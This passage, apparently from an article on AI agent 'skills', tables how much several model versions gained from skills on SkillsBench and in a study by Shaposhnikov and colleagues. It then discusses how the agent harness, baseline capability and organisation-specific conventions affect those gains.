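|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Claude Opus 4.7: +11.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: +8.4 |
| SkillsBench | MiniMax M2.7: +16.8 | MiniMax M3: +23.3 |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7: +18.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: +16.2 |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash: +20.0 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: +15.5 |

The harness can matter at least as much as the model version. In SkillsBench, Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. That 7.1-point difference is slightly larger than any between the versions in the table. Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

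A model needs some baseline ability before it can use a skill. The weakest models in both studies gained the least, which may explain why MiniMax M3 gained more than its less capable predecessor. Among models that can follow a skill well, Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that the smaller ones in a family generally gained more than the largest.

Better models may learn more of the standard procedures, but an organisation's own conventions may not appear in any training text. Without skills, Opus 4.8 scored only three points higher than Opus 4.7 for following instructions it hadn't seen.
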